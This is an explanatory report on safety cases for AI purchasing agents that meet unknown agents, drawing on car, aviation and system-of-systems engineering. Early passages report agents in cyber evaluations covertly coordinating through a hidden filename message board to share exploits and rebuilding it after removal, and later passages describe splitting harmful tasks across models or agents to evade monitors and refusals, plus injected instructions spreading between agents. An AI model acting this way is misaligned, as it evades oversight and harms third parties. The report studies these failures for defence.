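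But a developer can be wrong even about which of its own agents will interact. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board for sharing exploits. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

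Anderson adds that the UK's AI Security Institute reported something similar about Mythos 5. Copies of the model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

Neither incident is typical of ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluations and used models with weakened refusals on cyber tasks. Anderson also notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much other agents influenced them. Because both incidents involved agents from a single developer, they are weak evidence about how agents from different developers behave toward each other. They are still evidence against any safety case that assumes separate agents will stay isolated because nobody gave them a way to communicate.

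In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, it rated the risk from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anderson considers Anthropic's August report thoughtful and its view of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates failures that affect many agents at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its purchasing agent, each with a 0.1% chance of obeying a hostile message. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they fail independently, the company will usually see zero to two failures and has a chance to correct the fault after the first. If all the copies react alike, there is a one in 1,000 chance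 that they all fail at once. A sum of expected harms accounts for this only if the author works out how much worse each failure becomes when the others happen too. The four-step argument about detection is also weaker in this case, because there is no earlier attempt to detect before all the copies fail.

### What the system cards test

Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no evaluations with more than one agent. He named two exceptions: Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated vending business described earlier, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

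The exceptions measure different things. Anthropic's Opus 5 card lists "multi-agent orchestration" among its capability tests, alongside coding and computer use. Orchestration means directing a group of agents towards a shared task, so a good score is evidence that a deployer's own agents can work together, but little evidence of how Opus 5 would treat a seller's agent with opposing interests. Vending-Bench Arena comes much closer to testing this, but a safety case would still need to show why its results extend to unfamiliar competitors.

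Anthropic's newest card, published in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, may be a third exception. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, discusses one of the card's alignment sections under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". This heading suggests that Anthropic now examines whether its agents join in collective misbehaviour, which would be a sensible response to the summer's incidents. The card also has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems, which is relevant to instructions hidden in a seller's quote but not to dishonest bargaining or an offer to fix prices.

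On this evidence, Anderson's statement needs minor updates, but its main point still holds. Anthropic has run much richer experiments, including those with the lying scout and the rival programmers, but published them as research. To use them in a safety case, it would have to connect each result to a claim about a particular deployment.

Another reason that testing one agent is not enough, according to Anderson, is that safety properties often fail to carry over from individuals to groups. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each accept correction while the group they form does not. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If the parts went to agents from several developers, no developer's monitor would cover the whole task.

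### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the method's substance. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al., who wrote two of the founding papers, justify safety cases partly by their record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that this record supports using safety cases for AI only if the techniques behind it carry over too.

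Feakins, Habli and Morgan's main criticism of frontier AI safety cases is about timing. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and revise it until the system is retired. Frontier AI researchers have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and have answered largely by looking for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. They compare this with aviation, where the safety argument for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its design, and tests, such as those for bird strikes on propellers, are one part of that argument.

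They also criticize one published template for basing its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on test evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages of development affect one another.

Some of these criticisms matter more than others when an agent will meet unknown counterparts. A badly drawn diagram is easy to repair, but an argument that ends at release is a serious problem because the counterparts will keep changing afterwards. The traditional method does not solve this problem by itself. Feakins, Habli and Morgan demonstrate their approach on deceptive alignment and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, both hazards that arise from the model, but not on a hazard that arises from another developer's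 agent.

The criticised researchers had anticipated part of the complaint. Clymer and colleagues said they were focusing on deployment decisions, and that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed safety work across a system's life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge both points but consider the treatment too limited. They also discuss the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, though they agree that a badly made one becomes a rubber stamp.

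Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months, so they should stay more current than a safety case written once for release. They cover all of the company's models and safeguards and include claims about how it trained the models. However, the August edition covered events only up to 15 July. The agents that a purchasing agent deals with could change many times between editions, so regular publication would help only if someone also watched for changes that could not wait for the next report.

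### Advice and legal duties

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives the most direct official guidance. It includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with ten principles arranged by stage.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege; traceable identity; auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment; adversarial resilience; multi-agent stability |
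| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance; interruptibility; legibility; human oversight |

The list treats multi-agent stability as separate from adversarial resilience. The distinction is sound because agents can fail together when none is hostile, as Anthropic's agents did when they flooded a shared computing queue. A developer that reported only its defences against attack would omit such failures. Singapore AISI also puts stability under testing, and runtime assurance under operation, so a developer following the principles would need evidence before release and controls after it. Of these principles, the published cards are strongest on adversarial resilience and weakest on multi-agent stability.

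These principles are advice, and the main published arguments are also largely voluntary in form. Anthropic produces its risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change. In August, it revised the policy's thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says the reports may serve some regulatory requirements but are not designed to cover them all. It uses separate compliance documents for laws that set their own definition of catastrophic risk, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

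The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Act's duties fall mainly on the model's provider. A company that sends a purchasing agent onto the open web is usually only a deployer, although it decides which counterparts the agent will meet and how much it may spend with them.

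## Where does assured-autonomy engineering draw the boundary around a safety claim?

Self-driving cars share the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whom the manufacturer does not know and cannot control. Engineers treat these people as part of the environment, like rain or road markings, and assume limits on how they will behave. The safety claim holds as long as everyone stays within those limits. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems use a statistical version of the same idea. Both approaches rely on facts about vehicles that are hard to find equivalents for when an agent exchanges messages with unknown agents.

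### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is meant to work and its developer claims it is safe. A car's domain might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards body, lists traffic conditions alongside road type and weather, so the domain's definition includes the behaviour of other road users.

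The domain has to be detailed enough to capture differences that affect safety. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. An entry for "people" would be too crude, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. An entry for "sellers' agents" in a purchasing agent's domain would be at least as crude as "people", and developers have much less experience to draw on when deciding how to divide it.

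A system may also be deployed in a different domain from the one its developer designed for. In its *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA therefore proposes a second definition, the target operating domain, which describes the actual deployment. For example, a developer might design a purchasing agent to deal with established suppliers, and a deployer might then send it to find bargains on the open web.

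Engineers could often rely on a human operator to keep older machines within their operating domain, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this no longer works when nobody is driving. The vehicle itself must not start a trip outside its domain, and must respond acceptably if a sudden change forces it out mid-trip.

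In SACE, a method from the University of York, the top claim of the safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. This claim divides into one about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. To support the second, the developer must show that the system recognises the boundary of the context, crosses it safely, and has a strategy for minimising risk once outside.

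An autonomous system often has to recognise the boundary of its domain by measuring something else. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain excludes rain above a certain intensity. The car assumes it has reached the limit when its automatic wipers switch to their fastest setting, which is acceptable because they do so before the rain reaches the excluded intensity. The developer must also check whether the car could recognise the boundary too late, miss it or switch rapidly back and forth across it.

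A purchasing agent would have much more trouble with this step. Suppose its domain is "sellers that bargain honestly". Unlike rain, a dishonest seller has a strong incentive to avoid detection, so it will try to look like an honest one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for changes in a system's environment, using techniques that flag inputs unlike those the system was built for. These techniques might catch a seller's agent that uses a strange message format, but they would probably miss a polite, fluent message containing a false delivery date.

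What a system does when it leaves the domain can also cause harm. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of interference by robotaxis, and the fire department's count later reached 74. In many cases, according to Koopman and Widen, the vehicle stopped because it could not handle the situation safely, then obstructed emergency crews. No incident definitively led to an injury, but the delays created risk for people outside the vehicle. Handing control to a person is also difficult. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can need around 35 seconds to regain steady control of a car's steering, and someone who rarely has to intervene may also lose the skill to do so.

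### What four standards and methods require

Three standards address most of this subject for cars, and SACE applies to autonomous systems in general. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification was incomplete or the technology was not good enough. UL 4600 (2023), from the American standards organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor should consider. IEEE 2846, from the engineering association IEEE, covers only the assumptions developers make about other road users.

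| Document | Other road users | Leaving the domain |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Covers reasonably foreseeable misuse; excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use | Includes functional restrictions and handing over control among its safety measures |
| UL 4600 | Covers accidental and malicious physical acts, and changes in behaviour over the vehicle's life | Requires an argument that each exclusion from the domain does not itself create unacceptable risk |
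| IEEE 2846 | Lists the minimum assumptions about road users' movements that developers must consider in each scenario | Leaves open how the domain affects those assumptions |
| SACE | Requires analysis of interactions with other agents, including ones that have nothing to do with the task | Requires a separate argument for safety outside the domain |

The UL 4600 rule about exclusions is useful for agents as well as cars. In an example from UL, a developer excludes snow from the car's domain. The safety case must still cover snow that nobody forecast, so the developer argues that the car can stop in its lane and presents evidence that unexpected snow will be rare enough for this to be acceptable. A company could exclude hostile sellers from its agent's domain, but it would still have to show what happens when the agent meets one and how often it expects that to occur. The car developer can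 use weather records to estimate how often it will snow, but no comparable records exist for hostile agents.

Under ISO 21448, a developer sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then works to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes a developer can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Public roads change, but an open market for agents could produce new unknown scenarios each time a developer releases a model.

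The car standards also separate safety from security in a way that suits cars better than agents. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity, while UL 4600 calls for a security plan but leaves most of the detail to others. Separate teams can deal with a driver who brakes in front of a car and a hacker who breaks into its software, because the two use different routes. A seller's agent, however, can use one message to quote a price, misstate the warranty and try to make the buyer's agent ignore its instructions. The buyer's agent has to read such messages to do its job, so its safety case cannot leave attempts to override its instructions to a separate security document.

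### How IEEE 2846 bounds other people's behaviour

IEEE 2846 limits the assumptions about other road users to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, so a developer need not prepare for everything they could do. In slides issued shortly before the standard was published, IEEE (2022) defined this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The assumptions include how hard the vehicle in front might brake when a car is following it, and how fast a cyclist might move sideways when a car is passing.

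The standard lists the quantities that need a limit but leaves much of the choice of numbers to regulators and manufacturers. IEEE found only two relevant figures in regulation at the time. A German rule allows developers to assume that a vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule treats braking harder than 5 m/s² by an automated lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre. Developers can also take limits from recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) did for four driving scenarios.

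People vary a great deal, but only within physical limits. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, pedestrians at crosswalks averaged 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, and the fastest person running across a junction reached 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run. A developer who wanted to allow for every possible pedestrian would know roughly what top speed to assume.

IEEE's working group says that following the standard does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, and that the standard does not cover errors in perceiving or predicting other road users. A car's software could therefore include a correct assumption about how fast cyclists move and still fail to detect a cyclist.

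### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a mathematical model that turns such assumptions into rules for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They begin by conceding that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot prevent one of them from hitting it, and it could avoid all such situations only by staying off the road.

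They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and that can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. This is their interpretation of the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone else. The first of the model's five rules is not to hit another vehicle from behind. To follow it, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

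d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero, if the result is negative. The example below uses two cars travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe distance between the cars | To calculate |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 1 s |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
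| b | Least the rear car brakes after that time | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest the front car is assumed to brake | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. During its one-second response time, the rear car travels 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, 81.5 metres in total. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 56.5 metres.

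The proof that this works is by induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car must, once its response time is over, brake at the required rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Neither outcome involves a collision, so the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove the result for motion along the road, and then turned the verified model into code that preserves the guarantee.

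None of this verifies that 8 m/s² is the front car's true braking limit. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance rises to 61.5 metres. A rear car that has kept only 56.5 metres could hit it at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h, even though it followed the rule exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case and that the rear car cannot know the other car's true braking limit.

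The more cautious assumption that the front car could stop instantly would require the rear car to stay the full 81.5 metres behind, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to choose the parameters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes that choice as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. SACE uses the same following-distance calculation as an example and requires the developer to validate the calculation's assumptions and document them in the safety case.

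The model's fifth rule offers some protection when another driver breaks the assumptions, by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. An escape may not exist, but the car's duties continue after someone else has behaved unreasonably. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath it. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that moving off without first locating the injured person was a serious failure, whatever had caused the first collision.

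### Recorded traffic and the risk ratio

Aviation engineers can make a safety claim without a fixed limit on the other party's behaviour. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that detects the transponders of nearby aircraft and directs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

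To evaluate such a system, engineers use an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for example, has built encounter models from American radar recordings. The engineers estimate how often different combinations of speed, turn and climb occur, and generate a large number of simulated encounters with the same frequencies. They run each encounter once without the system and once with it, and compare the results:

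risk ratio = (probability of collision with the system) / (probability of collision without it)

If 1,000 of a million simulated aircraft encounters end in a collision without a collision-avoidance system and 100 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. Some of those 100 may be new collisions, which the system caused by sending an aircraft into the path of another that would have missed it. The ratio doesn't show how many are new, so engineers also count those separately.

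The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for this equipment, has specified different maximum ratios for different kinds of counterpart:

| The other aircraft | Maximum risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 0.18 |
| Has the system, but does not respond to it | 0.32 |
| Has the system and responds to it | 0.04 |

The permitted risk is eight times higher when an equipped aircraft fails to respond than when it responds. It is also higher than the risk permitted for an aircraft with no system, probably because coordination commits each aircraft to a manoeuvre that depends on the other. An agent developer could likewise report one figure for counterparts that follow a shared protocol and another for those that support the protocol but do not follow it.

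### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying passengers and a DHL Boeing carrying cargo were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance system told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

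The coordination between the two units had worked. The instruction to the Boeing was safe provided the Tupolev climbed, and the encounter would have counted as a success in a simulation where both crews obeyed. The guidance available to pilots was inconsistent about whether the system or the controller took priority, so the Tupolev's crew were not reckless. International rules later made clear that pilots should follow the system, and engineers revised the software so that it could better reverse an instruction when the other aircraft was not complying.

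A seller's agent could fail a buyer's agent in much the same way. It might correctly follow a negotiation protocol and agree to hold a price for an hour. If its owner then tells it to sell to someone else, that instruction conflicts with the agreement, and the buyer's agent can see only the agreement. Testing the protocol between two obedient agents would not reveal the problem.

### What limits a message from an unknown agent

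The following-distance argument depends on a limit on braking, which comes from friction between tyres and road. The purchasing agent's developer has no comparable limit on whether a seller's agent lies. The developer could try limiting the messages instead, since a communication channel can restrict how long they are, how often they arrive and what fields they contain. But these restrictions have little effect on what a message means, so a short, correctly formatted quote can still be a lie.

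The law also limits sellers, because rules on fraud and contracts apply to the business behind an agent, much as traffic law applies to a driver. But the law is a weaker basis for assuming good behaviour from an unknown agent than from an unknown driver. A car has a number plate, and a collision leaves visible damage. A buyer on the open web may not know which business it is dealing with, and may never discover that its own agent revealed the most it would pay.

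A deeper difference is that the effect of a message depends on the agent that receives it. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it slows by the same amount whichever car is behind it. But the same misleading message might fool one model and have no effect on another, as Anthropic's experiment with the lying scout showed. So a developer cannot use a single figure for the danger of sellers' messages to every buyer's agent.

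IEEE's test of a measurable rate of occurrence is hard to apply to agents because their behaviour can change much faster than human braking does. Braking changes slowly enough that last year's recordings are a fair guide to this year's traffic. But if one popular new model were as willing to fix prices as Fable 5, its release could make price-fixing offers common where they had been rare.

An encounter model for negotiations would also be harder to build from recordings. Engineers can replay recorded aircraft paths because, until the collision avoidance system issues an instruction, the other aircraft would mostly have flown the same way without the system. In a negotiation, each message is a reply to the previous one, so if a new safeguard makes the purchasing agent refuse the first offer, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. The developer would need a simulated seller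 that reacts realistically, and sellers on the open web might later learn to get around the safeguard. The risk ratio could still be useful for comparing safeguards against the same simulated sellers, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast of losses in the market.

Some of the reasoning behind the following distance does carry over if the developer applies the limits to its own agent. The worst the front car can do, leaving aside reversing, is stop dead, so the rear car can calculate the distance it needs for the worst case. The $20,000 budget sets a similar limit for the purchasing agent. If software outside the model enforces the budget, the claim that the agent will never pay more than $20,000 does not depend on what any seller sends, and part of the argument rests on runtime containment.

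The comparison also helps show which harms this approach leaves open. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car can calculate its proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. A spending cap works similarly, because payments to separate sellers add up. But disclosures that are harmless alone can be harmful together. The purchasing agent might give one seller its delivery date and another its preferred specification, and the two sellers could combine them. Limits on each conversation would not rule this out, so the safety case would need a claim about everything the agent discloses.

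A following car can also respond safely by braking, as long as it keeps its distance. The purchasing agent can respond safely by declining to buy, until it accepts an offer or sends confidential information. A developer could therefore treat those two actions much as Mobileye's model treats a shrinking gap, by requiring further checks before the agent takes either one.

### York's argument for general-purpose AI

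Habli and colleagues at York have made the most direct attempt to extend this tradition to general-purpose AI in open settings. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects several safety arguments that people usually write separately. The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. The second level, based on SACE, is about the system in its setting, and the third is about the AI model.

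This arrangement is useful mainly because it links a harm in the world to evidence about a model. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of one drug can injure a patient, so the researchers measured how often the model recommended large changes. It did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After they altered the model's inputs and training objective to discourage such changes, the figure fell to 8%. A developer could likewise start from a harm the purchasing agent might cause, such as leaking a price limit, and work back to a measurable property of the model. However, the sepsis researchers could test both versions on the same patient records, whereas the purchasing agent will meet other agents that may change their behavior to exploit it.

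The ethical argument requires the developer to rule out arrangements in which some people bear risk but receive no benefit, a requirement that car standards mostly leave out. A company might be satisfied with a purchasing agent that saves it money by joining a price-fixing arrangement, while other buyers pay more. Under the BIG argument, the safety case would have to consider those buyers.

Habli and colleagues also accept part of the frontier developers' approach. Some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever a model is used, so developers should show with high confidence that the model does not behave this way. The safety assessment should follow as soon as the deployment context is determined. That order works for a model that a hospital installs in one department. On the open web, the deployer can describe the agent's task and permissions, but part of the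 context remains undetermined as long as the agent can meet new counterparts.

The method inherits some limits from SACE. Hawkins and colleagues consider how one autonomous system interacts with others, but they do not explicitly cover the further implications of several systems collaborating. Their guidance also covers only work done before deployment, although the claims it supports extend over the system's whole life. Habli and colleagues call for monitoring and for regular updates to the safety case as new evidence arrives, but they do not specify how a deployer would detect a change in the population of agents its system meets.

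The BIG argument also has little practical evidence so far. Its examples include a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that detects wildfires and a test of one language model's resistance to misuse. None involves an agent that deals with another developer's agent. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for frontier models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny, and they say case studies are urgently needed.

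Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), researchers at York, write in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that open-world operation shifts the task from guaranteeing safety within known parameters to anticipating and mitigating the unexpected. For the purchasing agent, this changes the relative importance of the two top-level claims in a SACE argument. A car's developer can expect the vehicle to spend nearly all its time inside the defined context, and can treat departures as exceptions. A company whose agent deals with unknown sellers will often be unable to tell whether the agent is inside its defined context. Most of the safety case may therefore have to rest on the claim that the agent remains safe outside that context.

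## Where does system-of-systems engineering draw the boundary when nobody owns the whole?

The methods for cars and aircraft support a claim about one vehicle and treat everyone else as part of its surroundings. System-of-systems engineering starts from a whole whose parts belong to different organisations, such as an air defence network or the internet. Engineers can make a safety claim about the whole if someone has enough authority over the parts to back up that claim. In an open market for agents nobody has that authority, so a harm that arises from interactions between agents may fall outside every participant's safety case.

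### Maier's two criteria

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) requires the parts of a system of systems to have two kinds of independence, and later guidance builds on this definition. The parts have operational independence when each could still do useful work if the whole were taken apart. They have managerial independence when their owners actually run them separately, at least partly for their own purposes.

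A system of systems is made of parts that are useful on their own and managed separately, whatever its size, complexity or geographic spread. An air defence network qualifies if its radars and missile batteries answer to separate commands, even if they all sit on one ship. A single missile does not qualify, because its motor and sensor are not used or managed separately.

The International Space Station is an awkward case for Maier. Several national agencies developed its components, so NASA had only limited influence over whether a critical Russian component would arrive on time. But the components could do little on their own, and the station could not stay in orbit without the Russian one. Maier attributes some of the project's problems to this combination of close dependence and weak authority. A company would create the same combination on a smaller scale if it let its production schedule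 depend on one unknown seller's agent.

### Four types of system of systems

Maier described three types, which differ in how much control anyone has over the whole. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth, the acknowledged type, and the US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) adopted all four.

| Type | Authority over the whole | Example |
|---|---|---|
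| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes, which normally take priority over those of the parts | An air defence network under one command |
| Acknowledged | A manager has objectives and funding for the whole, but the owners of the parts keep control of them | Most of the US military programmes in the Department of Defense's survey |
| Collaborative | The owners agree on common purposes, and no central body can compel them | The internet |
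| Virtual | Nobody manages the whole, and its participants have no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web; a national economy |

The purchasing agent and the sellers' agents meet both of Maier's criteria. A seller's agent could serve other customers if the buyer disappeared, and each company runs its agent for its own profit. On the open web, nobody manages the market, and the buyer and sellers have opposing interests on price. Such a market is closest to Maier's virtual type and is much like his example of a national economy.

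Dahmann and Baldwin add that the systems in a virtual system of systems don't know about each other. That is only partly true here. The purchasing agent knows about the seller it bargains with, but not about that seller's other customers or the agents that supply it. A test with one buyer and one seller would leave out these indirect connections.

In another setting, the same agent would be part of a different type of system. If the company used it only to order from its own warehouses' agents, the system would be directed. A marketplace whose operator has objectives and a budget for the whole would be acknowledged, and a group of firms following a voluntary standard would be collaborative. These types roughly match the three governance tiers described earlier, but the federated tier covers both acknowledged and collaborative systems.

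Maier warns designers against mistaking one type for another. If they treat a collaborative system as directed, they will count on cooperation they cannot rely on. If they treat a virtual system as collaborative, its behaviour may surprise them, because participants can bring new purposes to it at any time. The Web, for example, began as a way to exchange scientific data and soon carried commerce and crime. A safety case for the purchasing agent would contain the second mistake if it cited a voluntary negotiation standard as though every seller followed it.

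This also limits how much a deployer can borrow from the discipline. The Department of Defense wrote its guide specifically for acknowledged systems, which have a manager, a budget and engineers assigned to the whole. Much of its advice is for those managers and engineers, and an open market has nobody in those roles.

Maier's work is more useful where authority is weak. He argues that when the parts of a system are highly independent, designers can design only the interfaces between them. They must choose carefully what to standardise and give participants a reason to comply. The group behind the MPEG video standards specified how to decompress a video but left compression open, so that firms could cooperate on compatibility and still compete on quality. A comparable standard for agents might define what counts as an offer and an acceptance but leave bargaining strategy open. It could prevent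 some misunderstandings, but a seller could comply with it fully and still deceive buyers.

### Hazards between parts that work as specified

Safety engineers look for hazards partly by asking how each component could fail and what would follow. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, explain that this is especially hard for a system of systems because its components are distributed, varied and autonomous, so failures can lead to accidents by many complex routes. As the title indicates, they instead explore those routes in simulation and use machine learning in the analysis.

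Some accidents start without a broken component. *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* describes how Britain's energy, transport, water and communications networks, which different operators run largely independently, together produce behaviour that none has alone. This behaviour includes useful properties, such as resilience, but also failures.

The purchasing agent could contribute to such a failure while doing exactly what its developer intended. Suppose 200 companies each need ten servers. Each company's agent asks five sellers to hold ten servers for an hour while it compares quotes, which is sensible. The companies need 2,000 servers, but the sellers' agents receive requests for 10,000. As specified, those agents raise prices as stock runs low. Buyers' agents respond by placing their holds earlier next time, which makes the apparent shortage worse. No agent has malfunctioned,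 lied or broken a rule, so an engineer would not find the fault by examining any one of them.

Computer networks have had similar problems. Maier reports that the internet's protocols were prone to collective failures, and that engineers had to set their parameters carefully to prevent collapse. The protocols also relied on what he calls a "good intentions" model, which left the network vulnerable to computers that misbehaved, by accident or on purpose. The more centralised telephone network also had widespread blackouts, so central control was not a complete solution.

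Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, expect software agents to take over roles in such systems that people used to fill. They highlight feedback loops and adaptation, along with two older concerns of safety engineering, single-point and common-cause failures. A single-point failure happens when one component can bring down the rest. Reid and colleagues give an example that would fit. An attacker takes over a server that provides a popular tool and hides instructions in its replies. Some agents obey them, others include them in a summary for another company's agent, and within hours the instructions reach dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another.

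In a common-cause failure, several components fail for the same reason. Copies of one model can fail this way. If two companies' agents run on the same model and misread a warranty clause in the same way, a company that compared the two readings might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Owning every part makes these hazards easier to study but does not remove them. An earlier study from the Gradient Institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that a single organisation controls. It warns that even in this setting "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It describes six failure modes, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. An organisation with full control can still test the whole system,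 change any agent in it and switch everything off.

No label guarantees that an analyst will find every hazard. *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* (Rae and Alexander, 2011) points out that no deterministic method exists for finding a system's full set of hazards. In the purchasing agent's case, the label mainly helps identify who has the authority to look for hazards and act on them.

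### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Developers usually test their models separately, which is not enough because models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using models that are now long out of date. They assumed an adversary who wants a harmful output, cannot produce it alone, and can send different parts of the job to different models.

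In one task, the adversary wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. A capable model that refused harmful requests did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model that rarely refused added the flaw. The pair with the largest gain succeeded in 43% of cases, compared with about 3% or less for either model alone. In a control, splitting the job but giving every part to the same model helped very little, so most of the gain came from combining the models.

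The size of the effect depended heavily on which models were paired. One weak model reached only 4% with the same capable partner, and another rose from 25% alone to 31%. The exact rates are uncertain, because one language model wrote the test questions and another judged the answers. Still, a rise from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by a few misjudged answers.

In the best pair, the capable model had been safe because it refused to help, and the weaker one because it lacked the skill. A partner can supply missing skill, so a claim that an agent is safe because it cannot do something depends on what other agents can do for it. New models could therefore undermine the claim after the agent is released, and Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

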